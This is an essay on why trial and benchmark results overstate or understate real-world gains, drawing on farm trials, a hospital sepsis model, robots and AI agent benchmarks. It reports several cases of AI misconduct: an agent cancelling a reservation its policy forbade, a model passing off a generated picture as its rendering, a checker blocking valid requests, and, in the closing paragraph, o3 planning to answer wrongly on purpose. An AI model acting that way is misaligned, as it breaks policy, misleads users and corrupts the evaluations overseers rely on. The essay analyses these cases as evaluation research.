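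On the maize plots, about 91% of plants survived with the package and 79% without it. Laajaj and colleagues suggest that the fertilizer may have suppressed *Striga* and helped more plants germinate and survive. The usual correction removes this benefit by adjusting both plots to 100% survival. If every surviving plant yielded the same, a treated plot would produce 91% of a full crop and a control plot 79%, but their corrected yields would be equal. Counting the failed plants lowered maize yields but restored this part of the gain, so the ratio barely changed.

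Adjusting for ordinary management lowered the predicted gain for both crops. Adjusting for ordinary soil and plot conditions lowered it further for soybean but raised it for maize, where the adjustments roughly cancelled out. The maize package apparently worked less well on the kind of land farmers offered for the trials than it would have on their other fields.

Results also varied widely around these averages. Even on the usual calculation, the soybean ratio averaged 12.5 but only 65% of farmers had a ratio above 2. After all the adjustments, the package covered its cost for about 85% of maize farmers and 47% of soybean farmers.

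### Why a fixed discount fails

Agronomists know that trials can overstate a product's performance, and some use rules of thumb to allow for this. Under one rule, they assume that farmers can attain yields 5 to 30% below the potential yield. Under another, they recommend a package only if its value-cost ratio is at least 2.

Neither rule would have caught the problem with soybean. Taking 30% off both gains leaves ratios of 8.8 for soybean and 2.7 for maize, so both packages still pass the second rule. Pushing soybean below break-even would take a discount of more than 92%, which would cut the maize ratio to about 0.3, so the farmer would also reject maize, the package that pays.

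No other percentage solves this, because multiplying both ratios by the same number never changes their order, and soybean drops from far above maize to far below it. The right correction was about −95% for soybean and +8% for maize, which nobody could have known without measuring the conditions.

### How far to trust the estimates

The equation explains only 19% to 26% of the variation in gains (adjusted R², which includes a penalty for the number of measurements used). It would therefore predict any one farmer's gain poorly, but it can still estimate a shift in the average, and many of the adjustments were statistically significant. A bigger worry is anything the researchers didn't measure that both affects the gain and differs between trial plots and ordinary land. Soil is a likely candidate because they sampled it only on the trial parcels. For other land they relied on farmers' answers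 about quality, slope and past use, so the soil adjustment is only partial.

The ratios leave out labour, which the researchers found hard to value on family farms. Applying fertilizer and harvesting a larger crop both take time, so all the ratios are too high. The extra labour would have to cost more than three times as much as the inputs to wipe out the profit on maize, but counting it would only make the result for soybean worse.

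Laajaj and colleagues also assume that farmers who bought the package would keep farming much as they do now. For some practices, such as weeding twice, they used each farmer's best practice on any of her other plots, which already allows for some improvement. If farmers improved more than that, or learned which of their fields responded best, the soybean package could do better than predicted.

The follow-up study suggests that such learning is slow. It compared the 48 trial villages with 48 others, chosen by lottery, that had no trials. *Improving Measurement of Farmers’ Skills in Western Kenya*, a summary from the randomised-research centre J-PAL, reports that taking part at first lowered farmers' profits on their own land. In the first season, profits were 949 Kenyan shillings lower for the more skilled farmers and 861 lower for the less skilled, against averages of about 8,500 and 6,000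 in the comparison villages. Both effects were only weakly significant.

Farmers kept trying the new inputs anyway, and some combined them wrongly. In the 2024 draft, the effect on profits turned positive for less skilled farmers by the fifth season. The version published under the same title in 2026, which Macours wrote with Laajaj, makes a weaker claim and reports no positive effect on profits for several seasons. This supports using farmers' existing practices to predict the first few years. It doesn't confirm the soybean ratio of 0.6, because the study measures how hosting a trial affects a farm's profits, not the gain from the package.

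### German farm yields and trial yields

Much of the evidence that farms do worse than trials concerns yield levels rather than gains. Germany requires official trials of new crop varieties before they can be sold. Laidig, Piepho and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops*, compared yields in these trials with national farm statistics for 1983 to 2012. By 2012, farm yields were 23% below trial yields for winter wheat and 43% below for winter rye. Their trend lines put wheat at about 10.1 tonnes per hectare in trials and 7.8 on farms.

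This doesn't show that the trials overstated what a new variety adds. Like the maize microbe in the earlier example, a new wheat could add as much on farms as in trials, even though farms yield less overall. National statistics can't be used to measure that gain because they have no control.

Farmers may also make more money by staying below trial yields. Laidig and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of the potential yield may be the most profitable level, because the last few bushels cost more to grow than they sell for. Much of rye's wide gap probably comes from where farmers grow it. *Breeding progress, variation, and correlation of grain and quality traits*, a later study of German rye, points to sandy, less fertile soils that tend to run short of water, and suggests farmers may also use less fertilizer and fungicide than the trials do.

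Changes in yield over time come closer to measuring a gain, but the results are mixed. *Breeding progress, environmental variation and correlation of winter wheat yield* (Laidig, Piepho and colleagues, 2016) found that winter wheat yields rose by 32% on farms and 24% in trials between 1983 and 2014. Part of that difference is because farms started with lower yields, so the same extra tonnage was a larger percentage increase. In the 2014 study, rye yields rose more than twice as fast in trials as on farms.

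*Breeding progress of grain and forage maize in long-term variety trials* (Laidig, Feike and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap narrowed from 30% to 23% for grain maize between 1987 and 2023, but widened from 15% to 32% for forage maize. The 2014 study had already linked poor farm results for forage maize to changes in farming. The crop had spread rapidly, mainly to supply biogas plants, and farmers were growing it in closer rotation and shifting scarce inputs to wheat and oilseed rape. These changes would not make a new variety's advantage in the trials less real.

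### What an AI evaluator would have to record

The Kenyan method should carry over to a workplace pilot of an AI tool, though this is an inference from the farm study. The evaluator would need each user's gain, measured against similar work done without the tool, and a record of the conditions behind it:

| Difference | Recorded in Kenya | Counterpart in an AI pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Missing plants and empty plots | Abandoned and rejected tasks, with results calculated with and without them |
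| Management | Weeds and land preparation | Time spent instructing the tool and checking its output, and help from the developer |
| Plot choice | Soil, past crops and distance from home | Type and difficulty of the tasks that users gave the tool |
| Farmer choice | Skills and wealth | Experience and skills of the users |
| Dropout | Yield in every season planted | Each user's results up to the day they stopped |

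Most of these records would also have to cover people and work outside the pilot. A company that tries a tool only with volunteers can't work out what its other staff would gain, however closely it watches the volunteers. It would also need to include some randomly chosen staff and look at their ordinary work. It would need a fair number of them, since even data from 336 farmers left most of the variation in gains unexplained.

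The task records matter because users may not choose the work an outsider would expect. Clerks in an accounts office might give the tool their simplest invoices or the messy ones they dislike, much as the Kenyan farmers offered poorer land. Either choice could make the pilot's average gain higher or lower than the gain across all the office's invoices, and the evaluator could correct for this only by knowing which invoices the clerks had kept for themselves.

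## What the test scores and what the user needs

Even when we know which invoices the clerks gave the tool, an accurate score can be a poor guide to what the office will get if the evaluator and the office disagree about what a finished invoice is. Suppose the evaluator counts an invoice as correct when the total matches. The office also needs the right supplier code every month, and it has to pay someone to check.

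### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

In programming, an automatic grader and the people who would maintain the code can both judge the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The AI system writes a patch, or set of changes to the code, and the grader runs tests on the result. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, also care whether the code is readable and follows their conventions.

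The nonprofit evaluator METR, in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), compared test results with maintainers' judgments of the same patches. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the SWE-bench problems, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

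Some of those rejections reflect how much reviewers vary. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance by maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points before it. The adjusted difference ranged from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest.

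The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which a contributor could fix after a comment or two. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't solve the problem. METR gave the AI systems only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise after feedback, and it thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. But it also asked maintainers to overlook the absence of new tests, which they would normally require.

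The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the 24 points may not apply to current models. METR found weak evidence that maintainer acceptance was improving more slowly than the automatic scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

Automatic graders also reject good work. METR had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid solution to one of 27 problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, and those tests can fail a different solution that works equally well.

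*AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) reports that developers on real projects often merged AI-written changes to build files, which control how a program is assembled, with few edits. This is closer to a field result than METR's experiment is, but few edits can result from light review as well as from good code. The paper calls for more careful vetting because some of the changes could spread poor practices.

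### When the grader is another AI model

Most offices have no automatic tests for their work, so a company that uses AI to answer customers may ask a language model to read each conversation and decide whether the agent did its job. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested this substitute on tau2-bench, a benchmark where an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent can change bookings and orders but must follow a written policy. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one.

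Im ran 2,160 conversations and scored each with both the benchmark and a judge model. When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark only 56.2% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the benchmark failed. The benchmark failed 1,007 conversations, and the judge passed 929 of them.

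In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed the conversation, but the benchmark's scoring failed it because the reservation was gone.

To find out which grader was more accurate, Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 conversations, without seeing any grader's verdict. The benchmark's scoring matched their labels in an estimated 82% of conversations, compared with 58% for the judge. They found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and the judge passed all 11, even when it was given the policy. The strongest judge model in the study passed six of the 11 without the policy. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled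 correctly.

A simple rule without AI also caught all 11. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one happened. It could hardly have missed these cases, since Im defined them as changes the task didn't call for. The rule is still useful to a company that can say in advance which requests should lead to a change.

The agents in this study were GPT-4.1 models from April 2025, so newer agents may make fewer forbidden changes. But part of the difficulty doesn't come from the models. Even after meeting to discuss criteria, the two people agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of conversations. A grader can't resolve this kind of disagreement for an office that hasn't decided what counts as following its own rules.

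### The Remote Labor Index

A farm scale that reads 10% heavy has little effect on the comparison in a strip trial, because it inflates the yields of treated and untreated strips alike. An AI judge that overrated every model equally would also be good enough for comparing them. Evidence from the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI judges overrate some models more than others.

The index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers and that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at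 least as good.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported a rate of 2.5% for the best agent. In July 2026, the index's makers published higher rates in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The center also gave the agents better tools and more time, so the newer models don't account for all the improvement.

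The center tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%, then tried it on newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it greatly exaggerated the improvement. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model. Spotting this meant opening the 3D model in the right software and inspecting it, which AI judges do badly.

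In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. This is the developer's own figure, and the index makers' July figures stop at Fable 5. Measuring the gap would require giving Fable 5.2 ordinary clients' projects and applying the same standard. Subtracting 15.8 from 41.3 wouldn't measure it, because the two figures are for different models. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, in the research group's benchmark catalogue, labels the index "Not enough info".

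### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The usual benchmark score is an average over single attempts, so it doesn't show how consistently a tool succeeds when it repeats a task. An accounts office needs that consistency because the tool has to read a supplier's invoice correctly every month, while a client who commissions one ring design needs only one success.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names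 GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, at 92.4%.

All five models got at least one right answer in every family, so their failures were mostly lapses in things they could do. But Kelly and colleagues built each family of easy questions from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the exam probably has more traps than ordinary office work. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, which should worry an office that scans paper invoices more than one that drafts emails.

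Small error rates also add up within a single job. Suppose a job has twenty steps, every step has to be right, and the tool gets each one right 97% of the time. If the steps are *independent*, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at another, the chance of a job with no errors is:

0.97²⁰ = 0.54

The tool that gets each step right 97% of the time would fail at nearly half of the jobs. It would need 99.7% accuracy on each step to finish 95% of them.

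But errors often share a cause, and then the 54% estimate is too low. If 3% of invoices are illegible and the tool fails every step on those and none on the others, it completes 97% of jobs. At the other extreme, if no job contains more than one error, the errors affect 20 × 3% = 60% of jobs and the tool completes only 40%. A tool that gets 97% of steps right may therefore complete anywhere from 40% to 97% of jobs correctly.

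*EarthRecord* (2026), which tests AI agents on questions about satellite images, shows that an agent's errors can cluster on the same questions. Claude Opus 5.5 tried 226 questions three times each and was right in 89% of attempts. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered about 158 questions correctly all three times and almost none wrongly all three times. Instead, it got 193 right every time and 20 wrong every time. Consistent failures like these are easier for users to manage than random ones, because users can learn which questions not to give the tool.

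The 97% may also fall as the job gets longer. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific investigations. One model solved 96% of one type of puzzle at an intermediate level but only 6% in the longest investigations. The individual stages were no harder, but older records had dropped out of the text the model could see at one time. An estimate made by multiplying its success rates on short jobs would have been far too high.

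A tool or a clerk may notice a mistake and correct it, but the calculation treats every wrong step as final. If they catch two errors out of three, the success rate per step rises from 97% to 99%, and the tool completes 82% of twenty-step jobs. In the Remote Labor Index tests, the Center for AI Safety got better results when a second agent criticised each piece of work and the first revised it. Success rates on the index also don't fall as projects get longer for human professionals, whereas a fixed chance of fatal error at each step would make them fall. However, hours of human work are only a rough substitute for the number of steps an AI takes.

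An agent's ability to recover from mistakes doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone. If it cancels a reservation, for example, the seat may go to someone else. Im tried adding checks before each change to the database, but they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the conversations Im traced, the checking model blocked valid requests because the summary it received left out facts such as the status of the order.

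### Which failures enter the average

The Kenyan soybean ratio halved when the researchers counted dead plants and empty plots. AI evaluators must similarly decide whether to count tasks that a model refuses or never gets to attempt.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes how this affected tests of Fable 5. Through the programming interface that most evaluators used, the model refused requests that its safeguards flagged. Evaluators could score a refusal as a failure or send the task to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded switches to Opus on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index.

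Suppose a model refuses 8 tasks out of 100 and gets 80% of the other 92 right. Its score is 80% if the evaluator leaves out the refusals and 73.6% if the evaluator counts them as failures. If an older model takes over the 8 refused tasks and gets half of them right, the combined score is 77.6%. The 77.6% figure suits a customer whose software switches models automatically, and 73.6% suits one whose software stops after a refusal. The 80% figure doesn't describe either customer's whole workload because it leaves out the refused tasks.

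Missing tests can matter as much as refusals. According to 新智元, US export controls interrupted the Remote Labor Index test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. The center's newsletter, *AISN #76*, reported a success rate of 16.1%, which matches 35 out of 218. The rate would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects and 23.8% if it had succeeded at all of them. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, which suggests that the center finished the remaining tests.

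Flaws in the benchmark cause some recorded failures. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the records of agents on the airline part of τ-Bench, the forerunner of tau2-bench. They found that the rate at which agents succeeded five times out of five was nearly 50% lower because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks. Evaluators should exclude such tasks from the average. As with bad yield-monitor readings, they should set the rule for removing them before checking which models' scores the tasks lower.

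### The cost of checking and repair

Even a score that counts every failure leaves out the work of finding and fixing them. For the accounts office, a simple calculation is:

time saved = time by hand − time to check − (share of failures × time to repair)

Suppose an invoice takes 10 minutes by hand and a failed one takes 12 minutes to repair, because the clerk has to undo the tool's entries first. The minutes saved per invoice then depend heavily on how long checking takes:

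| Tool's success rate | 2 minutes to check | 8 minutes to check |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | −4.0 |

A benchmark would rank the 97% tool first even if it saved less time than the other because its output took longer to check. The calculation also depends on the clerk catching every error. If she misses one in ten, the 97% tool still leaves three wrong invoices in every thousand, and a single payment to the wrong supplier could cost more than the saved time is worth.

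Work that is mostly right can still need a lot of repair. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own research group, such as designing graphics and planning projects, and graded the results by the standards they use for human work. The best two models scored 65% on average. The time a colleague would need to fix the rest depends on whether the problem is a few wrong labels or a flaw in the whole plan. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, which included those two, met the standard for an employee.

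Checking and repairing AI-written code may help explain why METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising now that it knows how often maintainers would reject patches that pass the tests. More recent models seem to speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

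The person who saves time with the tool may not be the one who checks its work. A volunteer who sends AI-written code to an open-source project saves her time but takes up the maintainers'. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at contributions that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. The maintainers' stated reasons included code that wouldn't build and fixes that were wrong, but they closed most of the contributions without comment or review.

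## Test conditions and working conditions

A product can pass a fair test and still be much less effective elsewhere if its effect depends on something the test site had and the new site lacks. A seed that resists an insect offers little benefit where that insect is rare. An AI tool that reads digital invoices without error may make mistakes in an office that photographs crumpled paper ones.

Researchers call this a problem of *external validity*, meaning how far a result holds outside the setting that produced it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, apply the term to the people, circumstances, periods and workflows in which an institution will use an AI system. They also point to a weakness in a common accuracy check, in which a developer splits one dataset at random, trains a model on one part and tests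 it on the other. Any quirk of the place that produced the data ends up in both parts, so the model may score well by relying on a quirk that the next site won't have.

### Bt cotton and the bollworm

Bt cotton carries a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, so the plant makes its own poison against bollworms, the caterpillars that do the most damage to the crop. In 2001 the Maharashtra Hybrid Seed Company, which produced the seed with Monsanto, began trials on Indian farms. Qaim and Zilberman (2003) reported the results in *Yield Effects of Genetically Modified Crops in Developing Countries*.

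Bionity's *Genetically modified cotton crops produced greater yields and reduced pesticide use* describes three adjacent plots on each of 157 farms: one with Bt cotton, one with the same hybrid without the Bt gene, and one with a local hybrid. This design isolated the effect of the gene well. The Bt plots yielded 80% more than the hybrid without the gene and 87% more than the local one, and farmers sprayed them against bollworm about a third as often.

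But bollworm infestation was heavy in 2001. Qaim (2003) notes in *Bt Cotton in India* that the 80% gain came under "severe pest pressure". In innovations-report's *Genetically Modified Cotton*, Qaim said the average gain was 60% in smaller trials between 1998 and 2001. In the United States and China, Bt cotton had raised yields by less than 10% on average.

One equally effective seed could produce all of these results. Suppose a pest-free field would yield 100 units and the gene prevents four-fifths of the damage wherever it is planted:

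| Crop lost without the gene | Yield without it | Yield with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 90 | 80% |
| 25% | 75 | 95 | 27% |
| 12% | 88 | 97.6 | 11% |

The top and bottom rows are close to real conditions. According to innovations-report, insects destroyed 50 to 60% of the cotton on small Indian farms but only about 12% in the United States, where farmers could afford more pesticide. An Indian farmer who relied on the American trials would have greatly underestimated how much the seed would help.

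The yield gain from Bt cotton was much smaller on commercial Indian farms than in the 2001 trials. In *Economic impacts and impact dynamics of Bt (Bacillus thuringiensis) cotton in India*, Kathage and Qaim (2012) estimated it at 24% per acre, using data collected from farms between 2002 and 2008. They corrected for differences between farmers who chose the seed and those who didn't. This correction matters because *Bias from farmer self-selection in genetically modified crop productivity estimates* found that more efficient Indian farmers adopted Bt cotton at a higher rate.

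The bad bollworm year probably explains only part of the 56-percentage-point gap between 80% and 24%, since even the 60% average from the earlier trials is 36 points above the farm figure. The controls also differed. The trial compared two versions of one hybrid side by side, while the farm data compared Bt cotton with whatever conventional varieties farmers grew, under their own spraying.

Profits diverged even more than yields. In Scientific American's *GM Crops Perform Far Better in Third World Than U.S*, Zilberman said that, at commercial seed prices, the trial results implied five times the profit per acre. Kathage and Qaim found a 50% increase in profit. Differences in yield produce larger percentage differences in profit because costs change less than the harvest does. If a crop sells for 100 and costs 80 to grow, an 80% larger harvest at the same total cost raises the profit from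 20 to 100. Farmers still benefited from the seed, and Kathage and Qaim found that the benefits held steady through 2008 and may have grown.

Subramanian (2023), in *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, surveyed cotton growers in one district of Karnataka in four seasons between 2012 and 2017. Their Bt cotton yields averaged 657, 976, 380 and 655 kilograms an acre. The pink bollworm had by then evolved resistance to both generations of Bt cotton, and in 2015, the worst season, it infested the crop so heavily that farmers gave up spraying.

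Subramanian concludes that Bt cotton no longer affected profits, but everyone in the sample grew Bt cotton, so there was no control group to test this. Without the gene, the same fields might have produced even less. Researchers also dispute the national figures. Edd Gent of SciDev.Net reports that one group attributed a rise in pesticide use above its earlier level to other pests, and that Qaim objected that they relied on simple graphs that ignored weather and farmers' education.

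### How far one season can mislead

The 2001 trial covered many farms but only one season. Rosenzweig and Udry (2019), in *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, worked out how misleading a single year can be. They write a farmer's profit as:

profit = *ε* × *y*(*a*, *s*) + *λ* − *a*

The value of the harvest, *y*, depends on *a*, the farmer's spending at planting, and on *s*, a shock such as rainfall that affects all the farms in an area. The other two terms, *ε* and *λ*, represent differences between farmers. Extra spending may pay well if the rains are good and lose money if they fail.

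A trial on a thousand farms averages out the differences between farmers, but all the farms have the same monsoon. The variance formula for trial networks therefore includes a term for the year, which adding farms doesn't reduce. A confidence interval calculated from one year's data leaves this term out, so it is too narrow for planning the next year.

Rosenzweig and Udry followed farmers in India and Ghana over several years and combined the results with long rainfall records. They calculated that, in both countries, a one-year estimate of the return on planting investments had a 5% chance of falling within 30 percentage points of the expected return. If the expected return were 50%, nineteen out of twenty one-year estimates would be below 20% or above 80%. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it counts only rainfall, and changes in crop prices affected the estimated returns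 by similar amounts.

Rosenzweig and Udry compared wet and dry villages in the same year, using 75 villages in Ghana, instead of waiting for wet and dry years. The results didn't match those from following the same farmers over time. Villages with more rain on average were also wealthier, so the comparison partly measured wealth.

Returns on other kinds of investment vary too. In Sri Lanka, the return on investment in small shops and workshops varied with the seasons. In Indonesia, the return to schooling changed with the oil price and the exchange rate. The economist Esther Duflo's estimate of that return, based on a single census year, was close to the average for the decade, but another census year would have given a considerably higher figure.

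Work in an accounts office also varies by season. A pilot in a quiet month poorly predicts performance in the weeks before the annual accounts are due, when invoices pile up and staff have less time to check them. Running the pilot in twenty offices wouldn't help if they all ran it in the same quiet month.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one of the main causes of death in American hospitals. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, offers hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record, including laboratory results and medication. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

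Researchers usually judge such a model by its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 50%. Epic's fact sheet reported an AUROC of 76% to 83%. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan's hospitals tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations there from 2018 and 2019 and got 63%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

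Some of the gap between the accuracy Epic claimed for its sepsis model and the accuracy the Michigan team found may come from scoring rather than from the change of site. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes to define it, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

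The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order goes into the record, and a model that uses medication data can raise its score in response. Counting that score would improve the AUROC even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Someone would have to apply both definitions to both sets of patients to find out how much of the gap came from the patients and how much from the scoring.

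A later study gives cleaner evidence about differences between sites, because one team compared the model across nine hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the team used more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to IHPI, the University of Michigan's health policy institute. One plausible reason is that very sick patients have abnormal test results whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder to tell which of them have it.

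Epic has since revised the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. TechTarget reports an average of 0.65 in a review of studies published up to August 2025, but Epic replied that most of those studies had tested first-generation models. Version 2 scored much higher than the original did in the 2021 Michigan study, although the comparison is inexact because the hospitals differ. Its performance still varied a lot between health systems, and most of its alerts were false.

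A model with a good AUROC can still raise many false alerts because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. At a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of alerts are right. At a second hospital, where only 20 of 1,000 have sepsis, it raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% are right. Nurses at the second hospital would find the model much less useful, even though it distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it equally well at both. Like the cotton gene, the model helps more where the problem it targets is common.

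Hospitals also differ in how they use the scores, which the model updates during a patient's stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested version 2 in two ways on the same patients. When evaluated once per hospitalisation, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. When evaluated on every prediction, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and gave about 24 false alerts for each true one. The higher AUROC suits a hospital that wants to know which patients to watch during their stay, while the lower one is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on a single alert.

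Some sepsis models perform well outside the hospitals they were developed for. Duke Health developed Sepsis Watch for its own hospitals, and *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. Emergency departments may be an easier setting than hospital wards, though. The second version of Epic's model also did somewhat better in an earlier study of emergency visits, with an AUROC of 0.90.

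### Robots, cars and the limits of a test site

The two robot success rates that Stanford HAI contrasts, 89.4% on simulated tasks and 12% on household ones, both come from simulation, so they don't show what happens when a robot leaves the laboratory. The highlights of its report describe the 12% as "real household tasks", but the only matching figure in the report's robotics section is 12.4%, from a simulated benchmark called BEHAVIOR-1K.

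The two benchmarks test very different tasks. The 89.4% score is for 18 short tasks on RLBench, such as picking up or stacking objects, with 100 demonstrations of each. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 activities that survey respondents said they would like a robot to do, and the robot has to move around a simulated home and complete a long series of steps. The best team in the 2025 competition finished 12.4% of the test tasks, or about 26% with partial credit. Most of the 77-point difference could therefore come from the length and difficulty of the tasks, though the scores also come from different systems.

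A like-for-like test would compare how well one robot clears the same table in a simulated kitchen and in a real one. The difference in performance would show the combined effect of slippery plates, poor light and everything else the simulation leaves out.

Robots already do some paid work in places that people have arranged to suit them. Stanford HAI reports that a humanoid robot from the company Figure AI spent 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where it loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. Without a count of dropped parts or the pace of a human worker, we can't calculate a success rate or a gain. The result is also weak evidence of how well a robot would work in a home, because parts arrive at a factory workstation much more regularly than laundry lands on a bedroom floor.

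Operators of driverless cars similarly choose where the cars run. By late 2025 Waymo was providing about 450,000 trips a week in American cities, but driverless services had mostly operated in areas with good weather, with people available off-site to take over when necessary. Engineers call the roads, weather and traffic in which a system is meant to work its *operational design domain*. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that these conditions are part of any claim about performance, so a good record in Phoenix isn't evidence that a car will drive well in snow.

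Comparing field records can go wrong in the same way as comparing benchmarks. A company whose cars drive more miles can report more crashes even if each mile is safer. Dividing crashes by miles corrects for distance but not for difficulty, since a mile on an empty suburban road is easier than one in a crowded city centre. Lin and colleagues describe a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The quality of that comparison depends on whether the human miles come from similar places and roads. Severe crashes are also so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in their rate.

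### Tests that understate what a product can do

Some test conditions are worse than working conditions. The Kenyan maize package apparently did worse on the plots farmers offered for the trials than it would have on their other land. AI agents can have the same disadvantage when an evaluator gives them less time, fewer tools or less compute than a customer would.

Agents produce a lot of text on long tasks. Developers count this text in *tokens*, or short pieces of words, and evaluators often cap the number because tokens cost money. Kirgis and colleagues cite research on cybersecurity agents whose performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens they used, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of points. If an agent solves 30% of tasks with one million tokens and gains 10 points for each tenfold increase, it solves 50% with 100 million. An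 evaluator who stopped at one million would report 30%, while a company that paid for 100 million would get 50% on the same tasks, a gap of −20 points.

Time limits have a similar effect. When a test cuts agents off after a fixed time, a slightly faster agent may finish many more tasks than a slower one that would have solved them a few minutes later. A customer who leaves either agent running overnight wouldn't notice the difference.

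Missing tools also limit agents' performance. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks in some evaluations, and that supplying a missing tool often improves performance by more than 10%. An agent could do better than it did in testing if an office's software works well with it, or worse if the office has an awkward old accounting system.

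A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3, an older OpenAI model, planned in its written reasoning to answer physics questions wrongly because a high score would bring a penalty. A low score in such a test would be a poor guide to the model's performance in a job where nothing discouraged right answers.

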